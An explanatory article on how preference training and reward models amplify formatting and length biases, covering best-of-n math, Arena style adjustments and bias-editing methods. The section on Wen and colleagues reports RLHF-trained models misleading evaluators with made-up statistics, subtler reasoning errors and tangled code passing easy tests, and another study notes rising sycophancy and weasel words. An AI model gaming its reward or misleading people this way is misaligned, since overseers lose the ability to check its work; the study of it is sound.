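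A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added back a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. Without the added pairs, the resulting reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51% of the time. When pairs favoring bold text made up 0.7% of the data, a few hundred in all, it chose bold text 88% of the time. With the same share of pairs favoring lists, it chose lists 77.5% of the time, and with only 0.14%, it chose them 71.5% of the time.

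### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Here is an invented example. For each prompt, a model has only two answers it might write, one right and one wrong, and each sample is equally likely to be either. One of the two is in markdown. The reward model has a formatting bonus b of 0.5, which would make it choose markdown in 69% of pairs of equally good answers. It picks its favorite unless all n samples happen to be the other answer, so the chance that the user gets a right answer is

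½ + (q − ½)(1 − 2^(1−n)),

where q is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the right answer higher. From the formula for pairs,

q = (1 − w)Φ(d + b) + wΦ(d − b),

where d is discrimination and w is the share of prompts on which the wrong answer is the one in markdown. The share of users who get markdown follows in the same way from how often the reward model scores the markdown answer higher.

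| Reward model and prompts | Result | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1.0, w = 50% | In markdown | 50% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| | Right | 50% | 66% | 77% | 81% |
| d = 0.2, w = 50% | In markdown | 50% | 59% | 66% | 69% |
| | Right | 50% | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| d = 0.2, w = 75% | In markdown | 50% | 58% | 63% | 65% |
| | Right | 50% | 49% | 48% | 48% |

Markdown becomes more common in all three cases. In the first, accuracy also rises, ending three points below the 84% that the same reward model would reach without a bonus. A preference for formatting reduces accuracy only slightly when the reward model is good at recognizing right answers.

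Accuracy falls only in the last case, because the bonus is larger than the reward model's discrimination and the markdown is mostly on the wrong answers. With these values of d and b, selection lowers accuracy once w passes about 69%. A discrimination of 0.2 is realistic for hard material, since the Gemma reward model in the RM-Bench section had a discrimination of only 0.06 on code. It is harder to say how often the wrong answer is the more formatted one, and this will differ from model to model.

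With only two possible answers, the effect nearly stops growing after four samples, but a real model can always write another version with one more heading. Training can also repeat the selection, so each round starts from the more heavily formatted answers that the last round produced.

### Bold text and lists after training

Zhang and colleagues measured both effects, first using best-of-n sampling with Llama 3 8B, a model that already used a lot of formatting. With the reward model they had biased towards bold text and lists, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model trained without any bold text or lists also raised both shares.

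The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text and trained it with three methods. The first two used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. To make each pair, the model wrote five answers to a prompt, and the researchers kept the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. The first method did this once with 60,000 prompts, and the second did it in three rounds of 20,000, with the updated model writing new answers each round. The third method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the model write answers throughout training and adjusts it towards higher rewards. The last two columns of the table are scores on school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval).

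| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| DPO in one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as DPO on all 60,000 at once. Most of the growth in bold text therefore came from repeating the cycle, with the reward model scoring the newly formatted answers.

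Preference training may lead to heavy formatting even without a planted bias. Two public models started from the same version of Llama 3, but their developers used reward models trained on larger sets of ordinary preference data. One of them, trained with repeated rounds of DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the models trained on the deliberately biased rewards. The other, trained with PPO, used bold text in 7.9% of its answers and lists in 57.4%.

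Accuracy changed much less than formatting did. Maths scores rose a little with DPO and fell a little with PPO, and programming scores hardly moved. But the model trained in three rounds increased its win rate from 10% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers and the scoring adjusts for length. Some of those wins may reflect real improvements that maths and programming tests miss. However, *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation between the two.

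The same mechanism applies to other tastes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in preference data biases the reward and then makes the trained model agree with users too readily.

### When the raters can't see the errors

In the two-answer example, a better reward model could fix the problem because the preference data still recorded which answers were right. If markdown also hides errors from the people or models that supply the preferences, the data itself becomes less accurate.

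Suppose raters have a discrimination of 1.0 and a formatting bonus of 0.5, and markdown also improves their impression of wrong answers by h = 0.5 because it makes the errors harder to see. The table shows how often they choose the right answer.

| Pair | Bonus only | Bonus and hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers plain | 84% | 84% |
| Both in markdown | 84% | 69% |
| Right answer plain, wrong one in markdown | 69% | 50% |
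| The same pair after subtracting the bonus | 84% | 69% |

Subtracting the bonus fully corrects the first column. In the second column, it raises the style-conflict pairs to 69%, the same as when both answers are in markdown, and no adjustment for style can raise them further without making other pairs worse. A developer who had only style-conflict pairs might subtract 1.0, because b and h look like a single bonus of that size in those pairs. This would bring them back to 84%, but it would also penalize right answers in markdown. Raters' choices between those answers and wrong answers in plain text would drop to 69%, instead of the 84% that the proper correction gives.

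The drop from 84% to 69% understates how much information is lost. A choice that is right 84% of the time provides about 0.37 bits of information about which answer is correct, while one that is right 69% of the time provides 0.11. A developer would need more than three times as many comparisons to learn as much.

A majority vote of five raters would be right 83% of the time, but only if different raters miss different errors. If a neat list of givens hides the same false conversion from all five, the majority will approve the wrong answer, and a reward model trained on their votes will learn to score it highly.

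### Trained models that people find harder to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is preference training that uses a reward model. Their small language models answered questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

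For the stories, the researchers trained one model with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests. The last two columns below show how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

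| Task and reward | Change in approval | Change in evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general | +9.4 points | +7.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 points | +15.6 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | +14.4 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Because the models got little or no better at the tasks, changes in approval and evaluator error can show whether people had only become more lenient. Accepting another wrong answer raises both approval and error, while accepting another right answer raises approval and lowers error. If the share of right answers stayed the same, newly accepted wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points of extra approval with the general reward, and for all of it with programs. With the task-specific reward, people accepted fewer right answers than before. Leniency alone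 would have led them to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so they seem to have become worse at telling the two apart.

Formatting that hides errors would produce this pattern, but Wen and colleagues did not isolate formatting as a cause. They read the answers and the evaluators' comments, and found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence, kept their arguments consistent and made subtler reasoning mistakes. One argument about open-access publishing cited made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator accepted the argument because of them.

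The programs suggest that poor structure can also hide errors. After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic. The students could no longer find the faulty part by reading, so they relied on running a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't careless.

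Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect came from faults in the training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model saw them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to write convincing answers but not correct ones.

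Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the story, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, but did not mention this in the original paper.

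The replication had no human evaluators and did not retest the task-specific reward or the programs. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. The human results still show that people can get worse at checking a model as its reward rises. But given the replication, they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, at least where the reward model has enough information to reward correct answers.

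*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. On questions designed to test political neutrality, vague "weasel words" became about 10% more common and empty rhetoric about 6%. These are changes in wording, so they are only weak evidence about markdown, but they show satisfaction and misleading language rising together.

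### How vote-based rankings adjust for style

Developers also use human votes to compare models, and the websites that collect these votes try to remove the effect of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang developed for Chatbot Arena. The method divides each difference in length or markdown between two answers by the total for both, so a difference of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. A regression then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win.

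| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

These coefficients are from August 2024. Assuming each feature was scaled to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins an otherwise even contest 56% of the time. The same increase in lists raises the win rate only to 51%. Leaving length out of the regression makes lists look more than three times as important, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

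Small coefficients can still change a ranking when models have similar scores. After adjustment for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The website, now called Arena, has since extended the method. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the emotional tone of the answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new way of collecting votes in 2026 introduced two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each. Scale AI adjusts its ranking for loading time too.

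In the more recent estimates from the French site Compar:IA, bold text is associated with 11% higher odds of winning after adjusting for length, compared with about 2% here. The two analyses use different voters, models and measures of formatting, so the difference doesn't show that people have come to like bold text more.

The votes don't record errors, so none of these adjustments can detect whether formatting hides them. If it did, the adjustment would also favor less accurate models. Suppose markdown adds 0.5 to the appeal of wrong answers and nothing to that of right ones, and that 20% of all answers are wrong. The regression would find an average style effect of about 0.1 and subtract it from every model that uses markdown. But a model that is wrong half the time gained 0.25 from markdown, while one that is wrong 2% of the time gained only 0.01. After the adjustment, the less accurate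 model's score would still be about 0.15 too high, and the more accurate model's would be about 0.09 too low.

More votes would not show why a formatted answer wins, because the two answers also differ in content. Readers may like the layout, the answer may be better, or readers may have missed its mistakes. LMSYS gives the example that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better.

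### Editing the reward model

Developers can also remove the bonus from the reward model before training with it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do this without retraining. The reward models they use turn each answer into a long list of numbers, then multiply those by a list of weights, w, to get the score. The researchers find the direction C in which the numbers tend to move as an answer becomes longer, say, or more heavily formatted. They then reduce the weights along it:

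w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

At λ = 1, the score no longer varies linearly with the attribute. The researchers have directions for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new set of answers, the method selects up to four of the seven to edit, without using data on which answers people preferred. The researchers choose λ to change the scores as much as possible while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by no more than two percentage points.

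One of their tests uses 1,000 style-conflict pairs from real Arena votes. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. The table also includes JudgeBiasBench, the test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, which here covers attractive formatting and six other superficial features.

| Reward model | Arena pairs, before | After | JudgeBiasBench, before | After |
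|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 78.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% | 63.2% | 76.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 69.6% | 57.8% | 63.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

Before the edits, most of the reward models scored the longer answer higher in about two thirds or more of the Arena pairs. Afterwards, their rankings matched the voters' choices about half the time on average. They also gained 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard pairs.

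In the Arena pairs, the shorter answer is always the "correct" one, so a program that ignored the content and picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The two-point limit rules out anything that crude, but the gain still doesn't show that the edited reward models understood the answers better. Voters may also have chosen carelessly, and nobody checked the answers for errors. Length seems to matter more than formatting here too, since for the Skywork model, the method ranked length first and formatting fourth among the attributes most in need of editing on these pairs.

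The researchers also trained two small models with the original and edited versions of the Mistral reward model, which gives a more recent measure of amplification, though of length rather than markdown. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model and to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 53% of its answers unnecessarily long before this training, 74% after training with the original, and 58% after training with the edited one. Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew from 301 words to 318 with the original and shrank to 291 with the edited one. Quality was about the same or slightly better with the edited reward model, but the comparison used only 100 prompts.

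Best-of-n sampling had a smaller effect than training. As n rose from 16 to 256, the Qwen answers that the original reward model selected grew from 246 words to 265.

### What users might lose

The bonus may be justified, though all of these corrections treat it as a mistake. A table may serve someone comparing three phones better than a perfectly accurate block of text. A model that learns to format from users' preferences has learned something true about what users want.

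Removing the bonus can therefore make a reward model worse at predicting what people want, as may have happened when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to give less weight to structure. The BiasReducer experiments couldn't have detected such a loss in the trained models' answers, because the judge was instructed not to raise the quality score for bullet points, headers or markdown by themselves. An answer that had lost a useful table would not lose points for layout alone.

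Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to produce two scores that add up to the overall preference. They penalized the model if the first score, meant for quality, rose or fell with the amount of bold text or the number of lists, and the second score absorbed the preference for formatting. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Separating the two scores lowered those rates to 50.5% and 53%, while accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same or improved. Deleting every training pair that contained these formatting patterns also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by four to eight points in every category.

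A developer with separate scores for quality and formatting could keep the formatting score but give it a small weight, or use it only to choose between answers whose quality scores are close. This would preserve the layout people like while making it harder for layout to outweigh a mistake the raters noticed. It wouldn't help with a mistake they missed, because the quality score would already include their good opinion of the wrong answer.
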